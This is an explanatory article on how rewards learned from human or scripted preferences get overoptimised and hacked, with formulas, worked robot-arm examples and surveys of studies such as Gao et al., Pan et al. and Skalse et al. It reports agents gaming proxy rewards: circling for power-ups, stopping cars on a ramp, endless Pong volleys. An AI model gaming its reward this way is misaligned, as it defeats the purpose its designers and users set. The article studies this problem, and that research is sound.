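# Reward model overoptimisation and reward hacking beyond language models

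## How a reward is learned from rated behaviour and then maximised

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as the software that controls a robot learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action. For a board game, a programmer can define it as one for a win and zero for a loss, but for many physical tasks nobody knows how to define it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where a simple formula over the robot's sensor readings will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what its designer wanted. They proposed learning the reward from people's judgements of behaviour instead. Researchers now use methods derived from this one on simulated and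 physical robots, image generators and language models.

A reward learned in this way is a proxy for what people want, accurate in some situations and wrong in others. An agent that maximises it for long enough can get worse at doing what people want while its score keeps rising. Researchers call this decline overoptimisation. Reward hacking is when an agent earns its score through behaviour that defeats the purpose of the reward. Both depend on how the reward was fitted and how the agent uses it.

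### The drawer task and its vocabulary

In one task from Meta-World, a widely used collection of simulated manipulation tasks, a Sawyer robot arm must pull open a drawer on a table. The attempt succeeds when the drawer extends beyond a set threshold. The *state* is a complete description of the scene at one moment. According to *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), Meta-World represents it as a list of 39 numbers that cover the gripper's position, whether the gripper is open, the object's position and orientation, and the goal position. An *action* is one small movement of the gripper, together with a command to open or close its fingers.

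The *policy*, usually a neural network, is the rule that picks the action. It takes in the state and gives a probability to each possible action, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. A *step* is one state and the action that the arm takes in it, a *trajectory* is the full sequence of steps in one attempt at the drawer, and a *segment* is a short stretch of a trajectory. Each step earns a reward $r_t$, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the trajectory:

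$$R(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps from now counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. At $\gamma = 1$, all rewards count equally. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

Two further quantities turn up in almost every training algorithm, and OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of a teaching text on the field, defines both. The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ onwards if the policy $\pi$ makes all the choices. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the first action is $a$, whatever the policy would have chosen. Their difference is the *advantage*:

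$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose the gripper is on the drawer handle, and the policy pulls with probability 0.6 and lets go with probability 0.4. If the average return is 8 after pulling and 3 after letting go, the value of the state is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6. Pulling then has an advantage of +2 and letting go has an advantage of −3, so training should make pulling more common. The *optimal advantage* compares an action with the best available action instead of the policy's average, so the best action scores zero and no action scores higher.

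### From two clips to a reward model

In the method of Christiano and colleagues, the agent never receives the true reward. On the drawer task, the method would start with an untrained policy that moves the arm more or less at random while the computer stores the trajectories. The program cuts pairs of segments, each one to two seconds long, from these trajectories and shows them to a person as video clips. The person marks one clip as better, marks the two as equally good, or declines to compare them, in which case the program discards the pair. Supervised learning then fits a neural network, the reward model $\hat r(s,a)$, to all the judgements collected so far, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise the sum of the predicted rewards. The improved policy produces behaviour that nobody has rated yet, and the person compares clips of that behaviour.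 The cycle repeats, with acting, rating and fitting all running at the same time.

The method is attractive because it requires little human time. Contractors took three to five seconds to make an average comparison. On eight simulated control tasks, policies trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward. The method also worked where no reward formula existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

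The experimenters also showed clips instead of single frames to save human effort. Raters needed some time just to understand the situation, so a longer clip yielded more information per judgement, though less per frame. When the experimenters cut the segments to one step, performance on the control tasks differed greatly, and they concluded that matching the earlier results would have taken many more comparisons. They asked for comparisons instead of marks out of ten because people found it much easier to compare two clips consistently.

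A comparison is one verdict on a whole clip, but the policy needs a number at every step. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, supplies the connection. It assumes that each step has a hidden reward, that the rater responds to the sum of these rewards over the segment (the *partial return*), and that the larger the difference between two sums, the more reliably the rater picks the higher one:

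$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \hat R_1}{\exp \hat R_1 + \exp \hat R_2} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(\hat R_1 - \hat R_2)\right)}, \qquad \hat R_i = \sum_t \hat r(s_t^i, a_t^i)$$

The left-hand side is the chance that the rater prefers segment 1 to segment 2. The far right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the two sums, an S-shaped curve that equals one half when the sums are equal and approaches 0 or 1 as the difference between them grows. Elo ratings in chess use the same principle, with players in place of segments. Researchers dispute whether raters respond to these sums, known as partial returns. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that raters respond to regret, which measures how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best possible ones.

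Take two segments of three steps each, with rewards that a half-trained reward model might assign to them:

| Step | Segment A | Reward | Segment B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gripper moves to the handle | 0.2 | gripper hovers above the handle | 0.3 |
| 2 | fingers close on the handle | 0.5 | fingers touch the handle | 0.4 |
| 3 | arm pulls, drawer slides | 0.9 | fingers slip off | −0.1 |
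| Sum | | 1.6 | | 0.6 |

The difference is 1.0, and the logistic function of 1.0 is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer A about 73% of the time.

Fitting means changing the network until such predictions agree with the labels. The usual measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, summed over the data set $\mathcal{D}$ of comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \mu_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \Big]$$

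Here $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0 if the rater chose segment 1, the reverse if the rater chose segment 2, and both are one half for a tie. If the rater chose A, this pair adds −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31 to the loss. If the rater chose B, it adds −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31 and changes the rewards much more. If the label was A and the six rewards can be adjusted independently, one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5 raises each reward in A by 0.13 and lowers each reward in B by 0.13, which raises the predicted preference for A from 0.73 to 0.86. The reward for touching the handle falls as much as the reward for slipping off it, because the loss depends only on the sum of the rewards in each segment.

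Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, since people make slips even when the better clip is obvious. This assumption lowers the prediction in the example from 0.73 to 0.71 and caps every prediction at 0.95. They also trained several reward models on different samples of the data and averaged their outputs. When choosing pairs of clips to show the rater, they favoured those on which the models disagreed, though on some tasks this made results worse. Comparisons between clips of equal length do not determine the zero point of the reward scale, because adding 5 to every step's reward would raise both sums in the table by 15 and leave the difference at 1.0. They therefore rescaled the rewards to an average of zero.

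### Who supplies the labels

The rater in this account is a person, but in most control research a program supplies the labels. Simulated tasks such as the drawer come with a reward function that their designers wrote by hand. An experimenter can hide that function from the agent, treat it as the true reward, and have a script pick the larger of the two sums. Labels made this way are called *oracle labels*. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call scripted labels common practice in evaluation. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, observe that most robotics research on learning from preferences uses them in place of people because of cost.

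Besides costing less than human raters, a simulated rater, or oracle, lets the experimenter compute how well the trained policy does by the rater's own reward function. This is impossible with human raters because nobody has access to the reward function in their heads. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for methods that learn a reward from rated behaviour, gives this as a reason for simulating the rater, along with speed. It matters a great deal for the study of overoptimisation, because overoptimisation is by definition a divergence between the proxy reward and the true reward, and detecting it requires measuring both.

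An oracle doesn't model human error. If clips A and B have true reward sums of 1.6 and 0.6, it picks A every time, while a rater who followed the Bradley–Terry formula would pick B in about a quarter of cases. Lee and colleagues wrote simulated raters with specific failings. One chose at random in proportion to the Bradley–Terry probabilities, another flipped one answer in ten, and a third gave more weight to the end of the clip. A fourth declared ties between similar clips, and a fifth skipped pairs in which neither clip showed anything worthwhile. The two leading algorithms of the time did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did poorly when labels could be wrong. Ties and skipped pairs didn't cause this harm, and on a hard task with a four-legged robot the algorithms did better with them than with the perfect oracle.

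The 2017 experiments are mostly reassuring about whether results with oracles carry over to people. On the simulated robots, human labels ranged from half as useful as oracle labels to equally useful, depending on the task. On one task people did better than the oracle, apparently because the instructions told them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. On one locomotion data set, though, Luu and colleagues had to use human labels because scripted labels were ineffective even in large quantities. An oracle's labels can also depend on things that no rater could see. The standard control tasks penalise large motor torques, which are invisible on video, so Christiano and colleagues removed those penalties.

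A newer source of labels is the vision-language model, which takes in both images and text. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave such a model two camera images and a one-sentence goal, had it write a comparison of the images, and then had it turn the comparison into a label. They dropped pairs for which it reported no difference. The method assumes that one or more images are enough to judge progress, which is reasonable for opening a drawer, one of their tasks. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (August 2026) still uses labels of this kind, with the Bradley–Terry loss, as a baseline on Meta-World. It reports one model call per comparison for the plain version and two for Wang and colleagues' version. Automatic labels are noisy, however, and *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) describes a system that keeps only high-confidence labels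 and sends uncertain pairs to an oracle.

### Staying close to a starting point

Where training begins from a policy that already behaves sensibly, engineers usually add a charge for moving away from it. They keep a frozen copy of the starting policy, the *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and at each state compare the probabilities that the two policies give to the possible actions. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one, averaged over the actions that the new policy takes. The policy then maximises predicted reward minus this charge, the *KL penalty*:

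$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_t \gamma^t \Big( \hat r(s_t, a_t) - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) \Big) \right]$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The discounted sum over visited states is the form suited to control, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) derives it. For language models, Lambert writes the same penalty over whole answers in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The penalty rises steeply for behaviour that the reference policy almost never showed. If the arm at the handle pulled with probability 0.6 under the reference policy and now pulls with probability 0.9, the divergence in that state is about 0.23. If the probability of an action rises from 0.001 to 0.5, the divergence is about 2.8.

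The penalty is used because a reward model is reliable only near the behaviour that raters have compared, and maximising its reward moves the policy away from that behaviour. Christiano and colleagues saw this happen when they collected labels only at the beginning of training and then left the reward model fixed. As the policy changed, it reached situations that the reward model had not been trained on, and its behaviour became bizarre by the standard of the true reward. In the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same volley repeated endlessly. Collecting new labels throughout training reduces the problem, but a rater has to keep working for as long as the policy is learning.

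People also rate whole segments while the policy trains on single steps, a mismatch that would remain even if every label were correct. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAWS* that the usual methods fit a model to segment comparisons and then query it on single steps, although many different assignments of reward to the steps would explain the same label. In the drawer example, rewards of 1.6, 0 and 0 for segment A fit the rater's choice exactly as well as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, but a policy trained on the first set would learn to reach for the handle and get nothing for pulling it.

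## Overoptimisation: when a rising measured reward lowers the true one

A reward model that scores some steps wrongly can still train a good policy for a while. Early in training, many of the changes that raise the predicted reward also help with the task. Later, the only changes that still raise the predicted reward may have no effect on task performance or make it worse. Economists know this pattern as Goodhart's law ("when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure"), and it has an exact definition in reinforcement learning.

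### Measuring the drop

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, compare a true reward $R_0$ and a proxy $R_1$ over a whole family of policies. The *optimisation pressure* $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the policy acts at random, and at 1 it is the best possible policy for the proxy. In between, the policy trades proxy reward against a bonus for randomness, which shrinks as the pressure rises. They rescale the true return $J_{R_0}$ so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The *normalised drop height* is then the final true return minus its peak:

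$$\text{NDH} = J_{R_0}(\pi_{1}) - \max_{\lambda \in [0,1]} J_{R_0}(\pi_\lambda)$$

If the true return climbs to 0.8 and ends at 0.6, the result is −0.2. A result of zero means that the hardest-optimised policy was also the best one. (When the paper counts drops, it treats their size as a positive number.)

A negative value doesn't prove overoptimisation on its own, because the true return must also rise before it falls. If a proxy rewards the robot arm for holding the drawer shut, the true return falls from the start. Its peak is the random starting policy, so the formula still gives a negative value, even though the proxy was never useful. Flawed proxies also don't always produce a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement as other possibilities. It gives the example of a proxy that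 equals the true reward plus a constant. This proxy gives every output the wrong score but still ranks them correctly, so picking the highest-scoring output does no harm.

Unstable training can look like overoptimisation on a plot of the true return alone. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows the performance of PPO, a standard training algorithm, declining on several simulated robots with longer training. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) reports that PPO collapses on the Atari game Phoenix with its usual settings. *The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a research robot platform, shows a simulated run that lost nearly all its reward after about 40 hours of learning and then recovered, for reasons its developers could not explain. In these cases the agents were trained and evaluated on the same reward, so there was no separate proxy return to rise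 while the true return fell.

Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting: an overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimised policy does get better at earning the proxy reward. A single true return can also hide damage. In *CriticHack* (2026), a robot policy's task success rises together with a specific failure.

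### The first measured curves

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) reported an early measurement of overoptimisation in a control task in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine games with rewards learned from comparisons and demonstrations. They then froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted return rose while the game score fell sharply. When they kept adding comparisons during training, such drops were only temporary and occurred mostly with noisy labels. The plots show a single run per game, so they establish that the effect occurs but not how large it usually is.

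Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the curve a formula, and their work is the usual historical reference for it. They studied language models. A large reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human raters and supplied the true, or "gold", score. It labelled pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models learned from the labels. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

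$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{init}}$, and the experimenters fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a height of $\beta d^*$. At $e \approx 2.7$ times that distance, the formula returns to zero and all the gain has gone. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$ and hence a later and higher peak. A KL penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve but didn't raise the curve, so it acted like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

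They found no equally clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since proposed one, again for language models, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$. When the amount of data is the limit, squaring the number of comparisons multiplies the gain by only about 1.4. Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons closely fitted the predicted dependence on $M$.

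Neither law necessarily applies to robots. Gao and colleagues cautioned against using KL divergence to compare different training methods, because a policy can change a lot in ways that affect neither reward, while a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour. An explanation that also covers control tasks has to start from what a policy does in its environment.

### Why the true return turns around

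Karwowski and colleagues begin by describing a policy in a different way. Instead of listing the probability of each action in each state, they list how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. This list is the *occupancy measure*:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ weights visits as it weights rewards. To get the expected return, multiply the visits to each state and action by the reward there and add up the results:

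$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

The return is therefore linear in the occupancy measure. The reward defines a direction in the space of occupancy measures. Moving in that direction raises the return at a constant rate, and moving at right angles to it leaves the return unchanged.

Only some occupancy measures are achievable. No entry can be negative, and the visits to a state must equal the chance of starting there plus $\gamma$ times the visits that lead into it. With finitely many states and actions, these conditions are a finite set of linear equations and inequalities, so their solutions form a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces and corners. Each corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state.

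Training on the proxy is then roughly a walk through the polytope in whichever direction raises the proxy return fastest. A policy that starts in the interior moves straight along the proxy's arrow. As long as the true reward's arrow is less than 90° away, the true return rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a face and can go no further in that direction, because some action already has a probability of zero. It then moves along the face in the direction closest to the proxy's arrow. This new direction may be more than 90° from the true reward's arrow, in which case every further gain in proxy return lowers the true return. The policy may reach many faces, and the true return may start to fall at any of these turns. The proxy return gained per unit of distance never increases along the way, so the direction of movement never gets closer to the proxy's arrow.

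The true return falls along the first face only if the angle between the two rewards exceeds the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to that face. Karwowski and colleagues measure these angles after discarding any component of a reward that no policy can influence. An angle of zero then means the two rewards rank all policies identically.

### A sorting arm with two states and two actions

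Suppose a robot arm lifts items from a conveyor belt, either fast or slowly. Each item is equally likely to be metal or glass, whatever the arm did before. The proxy reward measures speed, and is 2 for a fast lift of metal and 1 for a fast lift of glass. The true reward also accounts for breakages, and is 3 for a fast lift of metal and −1 for a fast lift of glass. Both rewards are 0 for a slow lift.

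With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted visits add up to 10, five for each material. If the arm lifts metal fast with probability $x$ and glass fast with probability $y$, the returns are

$$J_{\text{proxy}} = 5(2x + y), \qquad J_{\text{true}} = 5(3x - y)$$

The polytope is a square whose corners are the four deterministic policies. Training starts in the middle, at $x = y = 0.5$. The proxy return rises fastest if $x$ grows twice as fast as $y$, so the policy reaches the edge of the square at $x = 1$, $y = 0.75$. From there only $y$ can grow.

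| Policy | $x$ (metal fast) | $y$ (glass fast) | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Edge of the square | 1 | 0.75 | 13.75 | 11.25 |
| Best for the proxy | 1 | 1 | 15 | 10 |

On the first stretch of the path, the arm learns to hurry with metal, and the gain outweighs the loss from extra broken glass. On the second, it can only learn to break more glass. Over all policies the true return ranges from −5 to 15, so the normalised drop height on this path is (10 − 11.25) / 20, or about −0.06. The exact figure depends on the path. If training includes a bonus for randomness, the path turns more gradually, and the true return peaks at about 10.3 before falling by less than 2 per cent of the range.

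A fall was possible but not inevitable, because the 45° angle between the two rewards is larger than the 26.6° angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the edge. A true reward of 1 for fast metal and 3 for fast glass is also 45° from the proxy, but on the other side, and it rises all the way to the final corner.

Even a small angle between the proxy and true rewards isn't always safe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct an environment with three states: a common state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1, and a goal with a large reward. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the common state and stays there for a long time. Suppose that the goal is worth 20, that the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the common state at each step, and that the proxy wrongly gives the stepping stone +1. The two rewards are then only about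 5° apart. But an agent that stays on the stepping stone earns an average proxy reward of 1 per step, against about 0.2 for one that keeps returning to the goal. The best policy for the proxy therefore stays on the stepping stone forever and earns a true average of −1, the worst possible. Because no policy can visit the goal often, the polytope is nearly flat, so a slight change in the reward's direction is enough to make a different corner optimal.

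### How often it happens, and when to stop

To find out how common such drops are, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments. Some were grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, including a version with a cliff to avoid. Others had random transitions between up to 512 states, or were shaped like a branching tree. For each environment they drew two reward functions at random, made one the true reward, and blended the other with it in varying proportions to get proxies at a range of angles to it. Of the 30,400 data points, 19.3% showed a drop, and large drops were much rarer than small ones.

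In a follow-up on environments with random transitions, the true reward peaked earlier and dropped further when the proxy was at a wider angle to it, as expected from the geometry. But the angle explained only about 8% of the variation in the size of the drop, and the number of states had no detectable effect.

The geometry also yields a rule for stopping in time. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$. Training should stop before the first step from policy $\pi_i$ to $\pi_{i+1}$ for which

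$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\, \lVert M R_1 \rVert$$

The left-hand side is the gain in proxy return per unit of distance, and $M R_1$ is the part of the proxy reward that policies can influence. When the inequality holds, the next step would lower the return under at least one possible true reward within the angle $\theta$. In the sorting example, the gain per unit of distance along the edge is 0.45 times the gain on the first stretch. For $\theta = 45°$ the threshold is sin 45° ≈ 0.71, so the rule stops optimisation at the edge, where the true return peaks at 11.25. If the true reward instead gave 3 for fast glass, the rule would stop at the same place, with a return of 16.25 when 20 was possible.

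In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but it gave up a lot of true reward by stopping training early. The average loss was about 10% in the environments with random transitions, 20% in the trees, 30% in the ordinary grids and 44% in the cliff grids. These losses occur because the rule stops training as soon as continuing would lower any candidate reward, even if it would still raise most of them. The rule also needs a reliable bound on the angle, because a bound that is too small removes the guarantee and one that is too large stops training sooner than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly for cases in which avoiding a drop is essential.

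The 19.3% figure describes this collection of environments and is not a failure rate for robots. It depends on how the experimenters sampled the rewards, and many of their proxies were close blends of the true reward. The environments were also small enough for an algorithm to compute the policies directly, without a neural network. Most importantly, randomly drawn errors have no particular connection with the data, whereas a learned reward model's worst errors occur on behaviour that raters have seldom compared. Tests with random proxies therefore can't show how often training leads a policy to such behaviour.

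### Hand-written proxies and sudden transitions

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied mistakes that a designer might plausibly make, in larger environments. Their agents were neural networks that controlled cars on a simulated highway, set social-distancing rules in a model of a COVID epidemic, gave insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, or played the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine proxy rewards for these tasks. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced one consideration with another, and one measured only part of the road.

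They then varied the agents' capability. In the main experiment, they changed the number of network parameters by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. In further tests on single tasks, they varied the number of training steps, the precision of the actions and the quality of the observations. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases it fell suddenly, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*.

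On the highway, cars had to merge from a ramp. The true reward favoured short commutes, while one proxy favoured high average speed. Small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed by letting traffic on the main road flow freely, but the people in the stopped cars never arrived. Extrapolating from the results for smaller networks would not have predicted this change. In the epidemic model, the proxy left out political cost, which the true reward included. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see many signs of infection. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but incurred a political cost.

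These curves don't quite fit the definition, because each point is a separately trained agent of a different size, whereas overoptimisation concerns one policy under increasing optimisation pressure. The closest match is a test on Riverraid, with a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement. As training went on, the true reward first rose with the proxy and then declined, although making the network larger did not lower the true reward with the same proxy.

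The label "true reward" also deserves some caution. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment for a patient with little money. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin, which counted as a failure. *Correlated Proxies* reverses these roles in the same task, making health the true reward and the cost of insulin the proxy.

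Checking whether a proxy correlates with the true reward does not reliably screen out bad proxies. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation on trajectories from early and late in training. Only one proxy, average speed on the merging highway, correlated negatively, but others that correlated positively still led to worse behaviour. The researchers also tried to detect bad policies without the true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector performed close to chance or worse on at least one task.

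*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses these tasks to test a way of preventing overoptimisation. It trains the policy against the worst reward that has a given correlation with the proxy on the reference policy's behaviour. The method resembles the stopping rule, but it uses a correlation instead of an angle and lets the policy keep training. In five environments, the resulting policies had better worst-case returns than policies trained with a simpler penalty for departing from the reference policy's occupancy measure. The designer still has to choose the correlation in advance, and a lower value gives more protection but makes the policy follow the proxy less closely.

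## What counts as reward hacking, and a limit on policies that follows

Overoptimisation can be identified by comparing two curves, but identifying reward hacking requires a judgement about behaviour, and researchers disagree about what counts. A standard example is a boat-racing game that OpenAI researchers described in 2016. The agent scored points by picking up power-ups, and it learned to drive in circles collecting them instead of following the race track. This behaviour fits the informal definition of reward hacking, an unintended way of scoring well.

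That definition depends on what the designer intended, and an unintended solution can be a good one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions an agent that controlled a simulated running robot and discovered cartwheeling. The agent scored so far above earlier ones that it broke the simulator. Nobody intended cartwheels, but if the aim was to run fast, they may have been the better solution. An exact definition has to specify the true reward and what the behaviour is compared with.

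### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse and colleagues define a relation between two rewards over a given set of policies. A true reward $R_0$ and a proxy $R_1$ are *hackable* if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{R_1}(\pi') > J_{R_1}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{R_0}(\pi') < J_{R_0}(\pi)$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable* if switching from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*. An unhackable proxy may still give equal returns to two policies whose true returns differ, but it never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward.

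Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each clean room is truly worth 1, a proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Rounding can also make a proxy hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together (2.5) above the kitchen alone.

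The definition does not depend on the path that training takes. In the sorting example of the previous section, suppose the arm starts in the middle of the square and changes only by lifting glass fast slightly more often. Its proxy return rises and its true return falls, so the pair is hackable, even though training at first took a different direction and raised both returns.

### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

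Two kinds of unhackable pair have no practical use. In the first, at least one reward is *trivial*, meaning that every policy earns the same return from it, so it can't guide training. In the second, the two rewards are *equivalent*, meaning that they rank all policies identically, and the designer would already have to know the true ranking to write such a proxy. Skalse and colleagues proved that these are the only unhackable pairs over the set of all stochastic policies.

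The idea of the proof follows from the geometry of occupancy measures. Let $u_0$ and $u_1$ be arrows of length 1 in the directions of the true reward and the proxy, after discarding anything that no policy can influence, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. Now shift the occupancy measure slightly in the direction $u_1 - u_0$. The two returns change in proportion to

$$u_1 \cdot (u_1 - u_0) = 1 - \cos\theta \quad \text{(proxy)}, \qquad u_0 \cdot (u_1 - u_0) = \cos\theta - 1 \quad \text{(true)}$$

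Unless $\theta$ is zero, a policy that gives every action some probability can always shift in a way that raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. This is because its occupancy measure lies inside the polytope, with room to move in every direction. If $\theta$ is zero, the two rewards are equivalent.

Allowing random policies can make an unhackable proxy hackable. In the cleaning robot example, the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom was unhackable when the robot had to either clean each room or leave it. Now suppose the robot can clean a room with some probability. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0, while a policy that cleans the attic half the time and nothing else has a return of 0.5 on both. The worse policy now has the higher proxy return.

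The theorem still holds when only good policies are considered. It applies to any set with an *open* subset, which means the set contains a policy whose action probabilities can all vary slightly without the policy leaving the set. Examples are the set of policies within a small margin of the best proxy return and the set of policies that almost always take the same action in each state. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, an informal account on the AI Alignment Forum, adds that the result depends on the geometry of these decision problems and does not hold in general for arbitrary scoring functions on arbitrary sets.

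With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist. The proof gradually changes the true reward until the ranking of some pair of policies reverses. Just before the first reversal, the two policies must tie, and the reward at that moment is an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects one condition of this theorem by requiring that the occupancy measures not all lie on a single line. For example, if a robot's only policies are to clean a room never, half the time or always, any reward favours more cleaning, favours less, or ranks all three policies equally, so no useful proxy lies in between. The finite case covers all deterministic policies in a finite environment, but it usually excludes neural networks that output action probabilities, because they can adjust those probabilities continuously.

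The theorem proves only that a bad change of policy exists, and that change might be tiny or one that training would never make. The definition also treats the two rewards symmetrically, so it counts cases in which a policy scores badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, since an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They call their definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable pair of rewards need not lead to hacking. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and they recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting and checking the policy before anyone relies on it.

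### Worse than the starting point

If almost every proxy is hackable, the term "hackable" can't separate good proxies from bad ones. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, proposes a definition with two further conditions, both of which use the reference policy. The first excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The second sets a threshold below which a result counts as hacking.

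Rescale the occupancy measure so that it adds up to 1, and call it $\mu$. The return $J$ is then an average reward per step. Let $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The proxy must have a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward there:

$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{R_1 - J_{R_1}(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_1} \cdot \frac{R_0 - J_{R_0}(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_0}\right] > 0$$

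Hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for this proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy, $J_{R_0}(\pi) < J_{R_0}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The proxy may be very inaccurate for behaviour that the reference policy never shows.

For the merging highway, Laidlaw and colleagues used a standard model of human driving as the reference policy. Average speed correlated positively with short commutes under that policy, because human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation in agents in training, so the correlation depends on whose behaviour is measured as well as on the two rewards.

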